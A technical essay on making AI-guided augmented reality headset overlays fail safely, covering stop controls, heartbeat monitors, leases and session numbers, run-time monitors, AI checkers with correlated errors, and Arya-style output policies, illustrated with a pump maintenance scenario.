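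*An Augmented Reality Interface for Safer Human-Robot Interaction in Manufacturing* (Rybalskii, Kruusamäe and colleagues, 2024) describes a HoloLens 2 interface that depends on a wireless connection to clear its guidance. A worker assembles skis alongside a robot arm, and red spheres in the headset show where the arm's gripper is about to move. When the arm has finished, the robot's computer sends a "clear" message over the connection, the headset confirms receipt, and the computer plans the next movement. This is routine clearing, and the team didn't study an emergency stop. But if the connection drops before the message arrives, the spheres will stay in view unless the application has its own time limit.

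The confirmation in that system shows only that the message reached the headset. The spheres could remain if the application then hung. The FAA's advisory circular on cockpit displays, *AC 25-11B* (2014), recommends that a status indicator show the actual state of a system and not just the position of a switch. For an overlay, the "guidance stopped" notice should therefore appear only after the compositor has removed the guidance.

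Another reason to stop guidance at the compositor is that the application may hang. A hung application can't supply an empty image to replace its last one, so the compositor has to discard the old arrow itself.

A stop button drawn inside an application is weaker still. On the HoloLens, Cheng and colleagues placed a fully transparent object over a virtual one and blocked the user from selecting it. They could also surround the user with an invisible "cage" that stopped all the virtual objects from responding. On Google's ARCore platform, they forged user input to trigger an object no one had touched, and they could press a virtual reset button the same way. These attacks assume a malicious component inside the application, but a carelessly placed transparent panel could also block a stop button.

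### Keeping the stop in force

Emergency stop buttons must latch as soon as the contact opens, however slowly someone presses, according to Motor Control Warehouse's *E Stop safety measures*. This prevents "teasing", in which a half-pressed button interrupts the circuit and then springs back. On a headset, teasing would make the arrow disappear and then return, and the technician might take its return as confirmation that it was right.

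The latch also has to survive a restart. When a Chinook helicopter switches from one generator to another, the interruption in power returns the helmet display to its normal mode at minimum brightness, according to *TM 1-1520-240-10*. A pilot who had selected declutter would presumably get the full set of symbols back, though dimly. Similarly, if a headset stored its latch only in working memory, a battery change could restore guidance that the technician had stopped.

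People will rarely use a headset's stop button, so a fault in it can stay hidden for months. The FAA gives the same reason for having maintenance staff check backup display switches that crews don't normally touch. Staff could likewise test the stop button at the start of each shift.

### When the display is the wearer's only view

The US helicopter rule requires the pilot's view to remain adequate when the system is not operating. The rule covers only transparent displays, but its principle is useful for pass-through headsets too. A pass-through headset can't meet that condition with its power off, so its camera picture has to stay on when the guidance stops.

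The camera video must reach the compositor without passing through the guidance application, so that stopping the guidance doesn't cut off the wearer's view. Some applications process the video themselves, for example to recolour the scene or outline objects in it. If the stop shuts down such an application, the wearer loses the video along with the guidance. A safer design always keeps an unaltered camera layer available to the compositor, which can switch to it within a frame or two.

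This leaves the compositor as a single point of failure. On an optical display, a direct line from the button to the light source could serve as a backup, because the wearer can still see her surroundings when the display is dark. A pass-through headset would need a second, simpler path from cameras to screens. Without one, the wearer's last resort is to pull the headset off, so the manufacturer should make sure she can do so with one hand.

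### Sound, queued steps and actions already under way

Guidance can reach the technician through speech and vibration as well as through an arrow. If the agent has already sent a full sentence of speech to her earphones, she could hear "now loosen the bolts" after the arrow disappears. The stop must empty the audio buffer, end any vibration that signals a direction, and delete queued instructions. The compositor must also reject messages that the agent sent before the stop but that arrive after it.

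Actions outside the headset are harder to stop. Suppose the agent has told the plant's control system to close a motorised valve, and the valve is half closed. Cutting off the agent won't necessarily stop the valve, and stopping it there might be more dangerous than letting it close. ISO allows for a predetermined shutdown sequence in such cases. For an agent, a sensible sequence would cancel every action that hasn't started and leave those already under way to the plant's own safety controls. The headset would then show what remains uncertain, such as "valve closing, not confirmed".

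The technician also has to know what her button doesn't stop. ISO calls the part of a plant that a stop button controls the button's "span of control", and where there is more than one span, people must be able to identify each. She could think that a large red button on her headset stops the pump motor. If it stops only the guidance, the label has to make that clear, and the button's colour and shape should differ from those of the stop button on the wall.

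### Ways to trigger a stop

The choice of control depends on what the wearer's hands, voice and eyes are doing. The ratings below are based on how each method works, not on measurements.

| Method | Speed | With gloves or noise | Accidental activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical button | Fast if the hand is already there | Works in both if it is large enough | Knocks and snagged clothing |
| Voice | Slower: the wearer must finish the phrase | Gloves don't matter, noise does | Ordinary talk, or someone else's voice |
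| Hand gesture | Moderate: the cameras must see the hand | Noise doesn't matter, gloves can confuse tracking | Movements that are part of the job |
| Gaze | Moderate: the eyes must rest on a target | Works in both | A glance that lasts too long |
| Headset removal | Slow, especially with a helmet | Works in both, but thick gloves make it clumsier | Unlikely |
| Remote stop | Depends on the other person and the network | Works in both | A misread video feed |

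A physical button is the best main control for the pump job, but it is hard to place. Wearers of the HoloLens-based device in Camacho-Fidalgo and colleagues' mock ship often hit their heads, which could have triggered false stops if the helmet had a prominent button. ISO describes a protective shroud, a raised edge that keeps knocks off the button, but the shroud also makes the button harder to find with a gloved hand. A button on the chest or wrist would avoid low pipes and be easier to reach.

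Voice is a good second control because the technician may be holding a valve wheel with one hand and a ladder with the other. The headset should recognise a short fixed phrase without sending audio to a server. The word "stop" alone is a poor choice, since she and the remote expert will often say it to each other.

Unlike the button, gesture and gaze depend on the headset's tracking, which may be the part that has failed. Gaze usually also needs a visible target, so the wearer has to look away from the valve to remove the arrow on it.

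Taking the headset off removes the guidance from view even when all of the headset's software has crashed. But many headsets wake when the wearer puts them back on, so removal during guidance should set the latch too. If the display is mounted on a work helmet, taking it off may also mean taking off head protection.

The remote expert can help when the technician has accepted an error. He sees the valve through the camera feed and may know from a drawing that the arrow is on the wrong one. His stop command can't be the only one, because it travels over the same network that may have failed. He also shouldn't be able to restart guidance on his own while the technician has her hands on the pump.

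### How far the wearer walks before the arrow goes

The delay between the decision to stop and the disappearance of the guidance is a sum of four parts:

*T* = *t*(human action) + *t*(recognition) + *t*(compositor) + *t*(display)

Suppose the technician is following a path drawn on the floor, walking at a normal speed of 1.4 metres per second. The times below are assumed, to illustrate the sum.

| | Voice | Button under the finger |
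|---|---|---|
| Human action | 0.70 s | 0.25 s |
| Recognition | 0.56 s | 0.01 s |
| Compositor | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Display | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| **Total** | **1.30 s** | **0.30 s** |
| **Distance walked** | **1.8 m** | **0.4 m** |

The difference of 1.4 metres could decide whether she stops short of an open hatch or steps into it. A driver at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) would travel 39 metres and 9 metres during the same delays.

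Nearly all of the delay comes from the person and the recogniser, so halving the compositor and display times would save the technician less than 3 centimetres. The button's position matters far more. If she needs an extra second to find it on her helmet, stopping the guidance takes 1.3 seconds in total, which is no faster than using her voice. This is the practical reason for the aviation rule that the pilot's hands stay on the controls.

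The calculation starts when she decides to stop. If she first spends two seconds wondering whether the path is wrong, she walks another 2.8 metres whichever control she uses. A faster button therefore helps only a little with errors that people are slow to notice.

### Should hazard warnings stay on?

The hardest design question is whether a stop should clear everything or leave certain warnings in place. Suppose the pump room has a gas detector whose alarm also appears in the headset, and the technician presses stop because an arrow looks wrong while the gas alarm is on.

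One argument for clearing everything is the ISO rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences of pressing the button. A frightened user can understand an empty view because it has only one meaning. She may also not know which part of the display is wrong. If registration has failed, an outline around a hazard is as misplaced as the guidance arrow, and keeping it could send her towards the danger. Partial clearing also leaves her relying on a warning system that may have failed without her knowing.

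The ISO standard also supports keeping warnings, since it says a stop must not impair other protective functions. Aviation practice mostly follows this approach. On the Gulfstream, the required off control applies to the infrared picture, and a separate condition bars that picture from interfering with collision alerts and wind-shear guidance on the same display. The FAA suggests that a cockpit display could automatically remove unneeded items when an aircraft is at a dangerous angle but keep what the pilot needs to recover. A draft revision of the FAA's cockpit guidance, *Electronic Flight Displays*, adds detail on what decluttering should not remove. The Chinook's default declutter mode keeps airspeed, altitude, attitude (the aircraft's pitch and roll) and engine torque, according to *TM 1-1520-240-10*. *Head Up Display (HUD) and Vision Systems*, from the international pilots' federation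 IFALPA, similarly calls for a display that is available throughout the flight, with automatic or manual decluttering.

If an AI agent's instructions appeared alongside the red spheres in the ski assembly worker's view, clearing everything would hide the spheres, which show where the robot's arm will go next. The arm would keep moving, and a worker distracted by a bad instruction could reach into its path. But Rybalskii and colleagues had yet to test whether the spheres improve safety, so the benefit of keeping them is uncertain.

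The aviation examples are weaker support than they look, because decluttering is meant for an obstructed view, not for false symbols. Under the Chinook manual, a pilot may select declutter if symbols interfere with the outside view. If she suspects that the symbols are wrong, she has to compare them with the aircraft's instruments and take appropriate action. Keeping some symbols is reasonable when the problem is obstruction, but much less so when the problem is a false display, unless the remaining symbols come from a source that the fault can't have affected.

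A warning should therefore stay on the display only if it works independently of the guidance. The gas alarm qualifies if it has its own sensor, reaches the compositor without passing through the agent, and is presented as fixed text or a tone that needs no registration. A warning that the agent inferred from the camera doesn't qualify, however important it seems, because the agent may have based both the warning and the arrow on the same misreading. The site's safety staff should fix the list of permitted warnings in advance, and the stop notice should name them, for example "guidance stopped, gas alarm active". If the gas detector has its own wall siren, the headset can clear everything, because the technician will still hear the alarm.

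## Detecting failures that give no warning

The technician at the pump may have no reason to press a stop button if the agent has crashed and her view is empty, or if the arrow rests on the wrong valve. Software monitors can detect some of these faults. Each monitor compares one part of the system with something it should match, such as a clock, a counter or a printed marker, so it catches only faults that break that match. The simpler monitors will not detect an agent that runs normally but picks the wrong valve with high confidence.

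Engineers developed the lightweight monitors for computer networks and industrial machines. Applying them to overlays is a small extrapolation, since a headset and its agent are also computers on a network.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A heartbeat is a short message that one program sends to another at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the headset receives no heartbeat from the agent within a set time, called the timeout, it treats the agent as no longer running.

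Let τ be the timeout and d the longest time a message can take to arrive. In the worst case, the agent crashes right after sending a heartbeat. That heartbeat takes up to d to arrive, and the headset then restarts its timer, which runs out τ later. The headset therefore detects the crash within τ + d. Chen, Toueg and Aguilera give this limit for the simple method in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (2000). They explain that it is often a poor guarantee because the longest delay in many networks is orders of magnitude longer than the average.

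A shorter timeout detects a crash sooner but causes more false alarms, because the headset can't tell a lost or late heartbeat from a crash. Suppose the agent sends ten heartbeats a second, each takes 0.05 seconds to arrive, and the network loses 1% of them at random.

| Timeout | Crash detected within | What causes a false alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 0.20 s | One lost heartbeat | 360 an hour |
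| 0.25 s | 0.30 s | Two lost in a row | About 4 an hour |
| 0.35 s | 0.40 s | Three lost in a row | About one in 28 hours |

Waiting an extra fifth of a second makes false alarms 10,000 times rarer, but only if heartbeat losses are independent. Chen and colleagues make the same assumption and note that it holds only when heartbeats are far enough apart. If the technician walks behind a steel tank, the headset may lose every heartbeat for two seconds, which would trigger an alarm at any timeout in the table. The agent is still running, but the headset has no current judgement from it, so treating the guidance as lost is correct.

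The simple method is also more likely to raise a false alarm after an unusually fast heartbeat, because each heartbeat's arrival starts the timer for the next. Chen and colleagues replace the timer with a fixed schedule. The agent numbers its heartbeats and sends one every η seconds, and the headset checks for each one δ seconds after its sending time. If neither that heartbeat nor a later one has arrived, the headset suspects a crash. Detection takes at most δ + η seconds, however long messages take to arrive. Among all methods with the same heartbeat rate and the same limit on detection time, this one is the most likely to be right at a random moment.

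In the team's worked example, a user wants to detect crashes within 30 seconds, with at most one false alarm a month on average. The network loses 1% of messages and delays the rest by an average of 0.02 seconds. Sending a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and checking for it 20.03 seconds later meets both requirements. Thirty seconds is far too long for someone about to loosen bolts, so a headset would need much more frequent heartbeats.

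Chen and colleagues also show why accuracy alone is not enough to judge a detector. Two detectors can each be right 75% of the time while one makes four times as many mistakes, each a quarter as long. On a headset, the detector with more frequent mistakes would make the guidance flicker.

A watchdog timer does a similar job inside one device. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that restarts the processor unless the software resets it in time. It can therefore catch a hung program that cannot report its own failure.

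Heartbeats and watchdogs miss a partial hang, in which one loop keeps sending signals after the part that interprets the camera feed has stopped. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent send a heartbeat only after it has taken in a new frame and finished a full pass through its reasoning. This still doesn't detect mistakes in the reasoning, because an agent that has confused the suction and discharge valves will finish every pass on time.

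### Old data and frozen pictures

A live agent can also be working from old data. To detect this, the headset stamps each camera frame with its capture time, and every later stage passes the stamp along. The compositor subtracts the stamp from the current time to get the age of the evidence, and can let an instruction expire when its evidence is too old. If the agent stamped the instruction on completion instead, a judgement about a minute-old frame would look new. An instruction that draws on several streams should use the oldest stamp.

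An instruction can rely on old evidence even when the frame timestamps are correct. If the technician looks away from the pressure gauge, new frames keep arriving, but none of them shows the gauge. An instruction that depends on the gauge should therefore carry the time of the last frame in which the agent could read it. This is especially important for systems like TIM, which keep track of objects outside the camera's view.

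Timestamps also fail if a faulty camera driver keeps resending its last picture with a new time. A frame counter inside the camera sensor would reveal this, because its count would stop rising. A checksum, which is a short number calculated from all the pixels, would also reveal it. Sensor noise makes successive pictures differ slightly even when the camera faces a blank wall, so several identical checksums in a row almost certainly mean a frozen picture. On a pass-through headset, this check could catch a frozen view of the gauge while the wearer stands still.

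Checksums work less well on the overlay itself, because a text panel may stay the same for a minute even when nothing is wrong. Instead, the compositor can draw a small patch outside the visible area and change its colour in every frame. A circuit next to the display reads the patch. If the colour stops changing, the picture has frozen somewhere between the compositor and the screen. This check does not detect outdated content, however, because the patch keeps changing even if the compositor is redrawing an old "gauge at zero" panel 90 times a second.

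### Reference points for registration

To check registration, plant staff can fix a printed marker at a measured position on the pump. The headset calculates where the marker should appear in the camera image and compares that with where it actually appears. The gap is the registration error at that point.

One marker isn't enough to detect every misalignment. If the headset's map of the room is rotated by one degree around the marker, the marker itself shows no error, but a label two metres from it is off by about 3.5 centimetres, and one ten metres away by about 17. Markers should therefore sit close to the valves that the technician could confuse.

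Where markers are impractical, software can estimate how well tracking is likely to work. *Ambient Intelligence for Next-Generation AR* (Scargill, Eom and colleagues, 2023) explains that tracking depends on adequate light and visual texture. It describes the researchers' earlier system, which uses properties of the surroundings to predict how accurately a device will position virtual content. Such a prediction can warn of a dim or featureless room, but it doesn't measure the error of a particular arrow. The paper also proposes fixed cameras and other sensors in the room, since a headset's sensors cover only a small part of it at a time.

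On an optical see-through display, a camera check can pass while the wearer sees a misplaced arrow, because the camera isn't where her eye is. For example, the headset may have slipped down her nose. Registration checks also can't detect when a perfectly aligned arrow is on the wrong part, such as the discharge valve when the procedure calls for the suction valve.

### Simple monitors that can overrule the agent

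Software engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for machines whose control software is too complex to verify fully. A much simpler controller runs alongside the complex one, and a small monitor watches the state of the machine and switches to the simple controller while recovery is still possible. For example, an experimental autopilot might fly an aircraft until it comes within a set distance of the ground, when a simple climb routine takes over. Engineers use the term "run-time assurance" for this general approach, in which a trusted monitor limits an untrusted component during operation.

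This approach is attractive for AI agents because the monitor doesn't need information about why the complex software went wrong or even what it was trying to do. At the pump, the monitor could be a few lines of code that block "loosen the bolts" unless the plant's own pressure sensor reads zero and the motor switch reads "off". The simple alternative could be the plant's written checklist, or no guidance at all.

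Unlike an autopilot, an overlay causes harm through the person who follows it. Once the technician has read "loosen the bolts", removing the words won't make her forget them. The monitor therefore has to approve an instruction before the compositor shows it. The added delay is short because comparing two sensor readings takes almost no time.

The monitor also needs its own evidence. TIM's dependency graph has none, because it relies on the same perception models as the rest of the system. The graph otherwise looks like a Simplex monitor, since it is simple and can detect steps that the wearer has missed or done out of order. The survey *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) explains that order matters because an action that looks correct by itself can be a mistake at that point in the task.

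Even a monitor with separate sensors can apply only the rules that someone has written. The pressure rule would stop the most dangerous instruction at the pump, but it can't determine which valve the arrow should point to. Position switches on the valves could show that the technician has closed the wrong one, but only afterward. If the valves have no switches, the camera is the only source of evidence, and checking its images takes another AI model.

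### A second AI model as a checker

*ViDDAR* (Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova, 2025) describes a separate checker for augmented reality, which the team tested with a phone app. The checker compares the plain camera picture with the version that includes virtual content. To find obstructions, a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, names the most important real object in the scene. Other software traces the object's outline, and the checker raises an alarm if virtual content covers at least a quarter of it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the checker was right on 92% of 306 pairs of pictures and took about half a second. When the team instead asked GPT-4o directly whether something covered the object, accuracy fell to 81%.

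GPT-4o alone judged whether content was misleading. It was right on 82% of 114 pairs but took 9.6 seconds, long enough for the technician to turn a valve. In the current design, the user also has to request this check, so it can't help someone who suspects nothing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably be faster and more accurate.

The main gap for task guidance is in the definition of misleading content, so a better model wouldn't fix it. Xiu and colleagues count content as misleading only if it lines up with a real object, looks realistic and misrepresents the object. Their example is a virtual plant that makes a smart speaker look like a flowerpot. A glowing arrow on the wrong valve doesn't look realistic, so it falls outside the definition.

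A developer could instead ask the agent's own model to review each instruction. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of self-checking on questions about medical images, using six small open-weight models. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. After adjustment for how lenient each model was in general, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had produced the answer itself as when another model had.

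Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much. In 79% of cases, it made the same mistake or a compatible one. False acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones, but telling two nearly identical valves apart may be more like reading a subtle scan than recognizing an everyday photograph.

Using a different company's model as a checker helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Independent checkers may therefore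 become harder to find as models improve.

Having several models vote doesn't necessarily catch failures that give no warning. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. These were text questions, but *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar overlap in errors among models that process images. When two models got the same question wrong, they failed in the same way 71 to 76% of the time.

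If one in 200 of an agent's instructions is wrong and an independent checker misses 5% of the errors, one wrong instruction reaches the wearer for every 4,000 the agent gives. If the checker misses 71%, as in Jin and colleagues' self-checks, the rate is about one in 280, barely better than the one in 200 with no checker.

Jin and colleagues had more success asking narrow questions about visible details. Their method identifies a detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then asks the model to describe that detail without showing it either answer. In an early test, this caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12% of the correct ones. At the pump, a model could read the tag on the valve under the arrow without knowing which number to expect, and ordinary code could compare the result with the written procedure. A barcode on the valve would be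 better still, because it provides different evidence rather than another interpretation of the same picture.

### Whether the agent can report its own doubt

An agent could have less need for a separate checker if it reported low confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on yes-or-no questions about what two people in a conversation had in common. When maps were provided as images, the model's average confidence was 91 to 93%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 0.17 to 0.19 overall. The error was below 0.10 when the correct answer was "yes", but 0.40 to 0.52 when it was "no". The overall figure therefore understates the error in the cases that matter most for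 a checker, which must answer "no" when something is wrong.

A model's stated confidence may also have little connection with how it reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a model's reasoning and found that its confidence in what it had seen barely changed in 64 to 73% of cases. After training meant to improve calibration, the figure rose to 70 to 79%. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed confident errors and found that most came from visual details the model had misperceived or invented. Mistaking one valve for another is an error of this kind, so high confidence is weak evidence that an instruction is right, though low confidence is still a useful reason to withhold it.

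### Error detection in task assistants

Research on task assistants has mostly measured how well they detect the wearer's mistakes, not their own. The two problems overlap, since an assistant that can't detect whether a valve is closed will also give the next instruction at the wrong time.

*Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) examines tests that ask an assistant every few seconds whether the current step is complete and whether something has gone wrong. Mistake detection is scored with F1, which combines the share of mistakes found with the share of alarms that were right. On one benchmark, a timer that did not use the video and raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step scored 0.373, while the best published system scored 0.27. The timer would be useless as an assistant because it confirmed no step in time, but its score shows that a good result on such a benchmark doesn't prove that a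 model can see mistakes.

Even a large recent model, Qwen3.8-Max, raised false alarms in 52.9% of the cooking video steps that contained no mistake. Chen then trained a much smaller model on pairs of moments from the same recording. Both moments were equally far into a step, but only one called for the assistant to speak. The trained model raised false alarms in 7% of checks, compared with 18% after similar training without the pairs. It could also tell a finished step from an unfinished one in at least 90% of test pairs.

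In *PROVIA*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how many mistakes a detector finds at a fixed rate of false alarms. With a target of one false alarm per ten minutes of correct work, their system found 15% of mistakes in cooking videos and 3% in a more varied set of tasks. With a target of one per minute, it found 84% and 21%, but a rule that only counted steps found 83% on the cooking videos at the same target. On the varied tasks, PROVIA did better than the methods the team compared it with, but it still gave no warning about most mistakes at either target.

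### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one instruction in 200 is wrong. A checker detects 95% of the wrong instructions and raises a false alarm on 5% of the right ones. Over 20,000 instructions, it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong instruction** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Right instruction** | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
| **Total** | 1,090 | 18,910 | 20,000 |

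Only 95 of the 1,090 alarms, or about 9%, are true. The checker is fairly accurate, but right instructions are so much more common than wrong ones that false alarms on 5% of them far outnumber the true alarms. Even if the checker caught all 100 wrong instructions, only about 9% of its alarms would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

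The same arithmetic applies to published results. ViDDAR's alarms about misleading content were right 74% of the time in a test where about 39% of the pictures contained such content. Its results imply 13 false alarms on 70 harmless pictures. If only one picture in 200 were misleading and the error rates stayed the same, only about 2% of its alarms would be true.

Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If the checker examined a correct instruction every five seconds for a minute, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 46% chance of raising at least one. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower. A second checker that reviews only the alarms can help. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, it would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 9% to 64%, but a checker that made the same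 mistakes as the first would add nothing.

One wrong instruction in 200 may be optimistic for some uses. On *CRAG-MM* (2025), a benchmark that includes pictures like those from smart glasses, leading commercial systems scored only 32% for truthfulness on single questions and 45% on longer conversations. Those systems answered open questions about whatever was in view, which is harder than following a known procedure, and newer ones may do better. If one instruction in five were wrong, 83% of the same checker's alarms would be true. So as the agent improves, each alarm is less likely to be true, even though the wearer is safer overall.

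For a pump job with 40 instructions, the checker in the table would raise about two alarms per job, but only about one true alarm every five jobs. A technician would soon learn that alarms are usually wrong. Chen's study of task assistants cites earlier research in which false or repeated alerts made people less likely to act on the next one. If she ignores the alarms, the checker no longer protects her, despite its 95% detection rate.

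Removing the guidance automatically doesn't depend on her response, but it interrupts her twice per job, usually for no reason. Given the numbers in the table, automatic removal prevents more harm than it causes only if following a wrong instruction is more than about ten times as bad as losing a correct one. That is plausible for "loosen the bolts", so the system could withhold that instruction until someone confirms it. It is unlikely for "wipe the housing", which the system could merely mark as doubtful. Automatic removal is easier to justify after a missed heartbeat, which is direct evidence that the headset has no current guidance.

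The absence of an alarm is much more informative than an alarm. In the table, about one instruction in 3,800 is wrong when the checker raises no alarm, compared with one in 200 without a checker. But a crashed checker also raises no alarms, so the checker needs its own heartbeat and regular tests with instructions that developers know are wrong. The compositor must never show these test instructions to the wearer.

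## Preventing stale and conflicting overlays

The data centre stalls just after the agent draws an arrow on the pump's drain valve with the words "open valve". The arrow stays up because the compositor has received no command to remove it. The remote expert sees on the camera feed that the drain hose is loose and draws "keep closed" on the same valve. The technician now sees two opposite instructions, both sharp and well aligned, and can't tell which is newer. A backup agent that started when the first one stalled could cause the same conflict.

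Programs that share data across several computers have long had problems with stale and conflicting data. The usual remedies are leases, single ownership and session numbers, and a compositor could apply all of them with a few lines of code. These remedies come from distributed computing rather than experiments on overlays, and the timings below are assumptions.

### Leases

A lease is permission to display an overlay, and it expires unless the agent renews it. If the agent stalls, the renewals stop and an overlay such as an "open valve" arrow disappears by itself. Without a lease, the arrow would stay up until somebody sent a command to remove it, which a stalled agent would not do.

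How long a stale arrow can remain depends on when the lease starts. If the compositor starts the lease when a renewal arrives, a slow network keeps the arrow visible for longer. Let *L* be the length of the lease, *d* the longest network delay and *f* the time the display needs to change. An agent could send a renewal and immediately stall, so the arrow could remain for *d* + *L* + *f* after the stall.

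It is better to start the lease at the capture time of the camera frame on which the instruction is based. The agent sends this timestamp back with each renewal. The arrow then disappears at most *L* + *f* after the capture, however slow the network is. The headset both captures the frame and checks the lease, so the data centre's clock doesn't matter.

If a lease is too short, valid guidance disappears and reappears between renewals. Suppose each instruction is based on a frame that is 0.5 seconds old on arrival, and renewals arrive every 0.2 seconds. The evidence is then up to 0.7 seconds old just before the next renewal, or 0.9 seconds if the network loses one. A one-second lease covers both cases. Adding three display frames at 90 frames a second means a stale arrow can remain for about 1.03 seconds, long enough for the technician to walk 1.4 metres.

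A model that takes ten seconds to interpret a frame needs a lease of more than ten seconds. If a faster component, such as the head tracker, renewed the lease in the meantime, the arrow would stay up even though that component has no information about the valve.

When a lease expires, the compositor should show "guidance lost" instead of an empty view.

### One owner per instruction

The lease removes the orphaned arrow, but the technician still sees both conflicting instructions for up to a second. If the agent is slow rather than stalled, it keeps renewing its lease and both stay on the display.

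The compositor can prevent this by accepting instructions from only one owner at a time. When the expert takes over, he becomes the owner, and the agent's arrow disappears in the same frame that "keep closed" appears. Ownership could also be split, so that the expert controls the drain valve while the agent continues with the rest of the pump. But the compositor would then have to recognise that "drain valve" and "the valve by your left knee" are the same object. Unless every instruction includes the valve's tag number, a single owner for the whole task is safer.

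*ARTOO-DARTU* (Fronk, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a HoloLens 2 application with a simple version of this rule. The application draws a mobile robot's planned path on the floor and overwrites the old path whenever the robot gets a new destination, so outdated paths don't pile up. If the robot loses contact, however, no new path arrives, and the old one would presumably stay up. Replacement therefore works best together with a lease.

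Single ownership hides contradictions that would warn the technician that something is wrong. If the expert is mistaken and the agent was right, the technician sees only the expert's mistaken instruction. The compositor could reduce this risk with a short notice such as "expert replaced: open valve", which records the disagreement without leaving both instructions in force.

Overlays from a single owner can also conflict. An agent might draw an arrow pointing left and write "turn right" beside it, particularly if a separate language model rewrites the text. Developers can avoid many such errors by generating the arrow, the icon and the words from a single record, such as "action: open; object: drain valve".

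### Session numbers

Messages can arrive late. Suppose the agent sends "open valve" a moment before the technician presses stop, and the network delays the message by half a second. She resets the system, the agent becomes the owner again, and the old message arrives. It comes from the right sender and its lease may still be valid.

A session number lets the compositor reject messages that arrive late. The compositor raises the number whenever guidance stops, restarts or changes owner, and tells the new owner the current value. Every message must carry that value. If the agent was in session 7 before a stop, the stop starts session 8 and the restart starts session 9, so the compositor discards a late message from session 7.

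The whole scheme fits in a short program:

```
when guidance stops, restarts or changes hands:
    session = session + 1        (keep this value after a power cut)
    owner = the new owner, or nobody after a stop
    last_number = 0
    instruction = none

when a message arrives:
    if message.session ≠ session: discard it
    if message.sender ≠ owner: discard it
    if message.number ≤ last_number: discard it
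    last_number = message.number
    instruction = message.instruction
    expiry = message.frame_time + lease

before drawing each frame:
    if there is an instruction and now ≥ expiry:
        instruction = none
        show "guidance lost"
```

The message number prevents an older message from replacing a newer one within a session. If the agent sends "open valve" and then corrects it to "keep closed", the network may deliver the correction first, and the compositor must then ignore "open valve" when it arrives. The session counter has to survive a power cut. If it restarted at zero, it would eventually repeat old values, and a message from an earlier session could match the current one.

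None of this makes an instruction correct, since an agent that has confused two valves can still renew its lease on time.

### Arya's output policies

The owner's newest instruction can also cover the pressure gauge. To prevent that, the compositor needs an output policy, a rule that limits what an application may display. Lebeck, Ruth and colleagues built Arya, a prototype platform, to test such policies (*Securing Augmented Reality Output*, 2017). At the time, Microsoft advised HoloLens developers not to cover too much of the wearer's view, but the headset didn't enforce this. The headset avoided conflicts between applications by running only one immersive application at a time.

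Arya treats the operating system as trusted and applications as untrusted, since they may be malicious or buggy. An application can't draw directly on the display. It calls the operating system to create "AR objects", which are pieces of virtual content with properties such as size, opacity and speed. In an ordinary window, the application controls every pixel in a rectangle, so the system can only show or hide the whole window. With AR objects, Arya can make one arrow transparent without changing the rest of the application's output.

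The system also needs to know what is behind each overlay. Arya gets this from recognisers, system programs that find things like people, cars and signs in the camera feed. Other researchers had proposed recognisers for privacy, so that an application could get the locations of tables, for example, without receiving the whole video. Lebeck and colleagues use them to provide the output policies with information about what an overlay might be hiding.

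Each policy has a condition and a mechanism, which is the action the system takes when the condition is true. A condition can refer to a property of the object, its relation to something else, or the general situation, such as whether the car is moving. One policy makes an object fully transparent if it covers a pedestrian or a road sign. Another denies any request for a "head-locked" object, which stays at a fixed place in the display wherever the wearer looks. Policy writers choose from a fixed set of conditions and mechanisms, because a faulty policy written in arbitrary code could freeze the display or do as much harm as a faulty application.

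The team adapted most of its ten policies from existing rules. The ban on covering road signs comes from Portland's guidelines on trees, and the ban on covering exit signs comes from US workplace safety regulations.

### Why the policies can't conflict

If one policy sets an arrow's opacity to exactly 50% and another sets it to exactly 30%, no opacity satisfies both, and the arrow's opacity could switch back and forth between the two values.

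Arya treats them as upper limits instead. An opacity of 30% is within both limits, so the arrow gets 30%. If an application asks for opacity *a* and the active policies set limits *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the result is

opacity = min(*a*, *c*₁, *c*₂, …)

Because the system uses the lowest limit, the order in which it applies the policies doesn't matter. If a third policy with a limit of 60% becomes active, the arrow stays at 30% opacity. Adding a policy can lower the opacity but never raise it, and a fully transparent arrow satisfies any set of limits.

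Policies may make a virtual object smaller, slower or more transparent, remove it, or block its creation. All of these bring the view closer to the unaltered scene. They may not move an object, because a policy that moved an arrow off a pedestrian might put it over a road sign, where another policy would move it back.

Lebeck and colleagues call the design fail-safe because a bad policy can only remove content. That description is reasonable for games and advertisements but too generous for guidance, because a bad policy could hide a "keep closed" instruction and the technician would take the empty view as permission. Arya notifies the application when a limit on its object changes, but leaves it to the application whether to tell the wearer.

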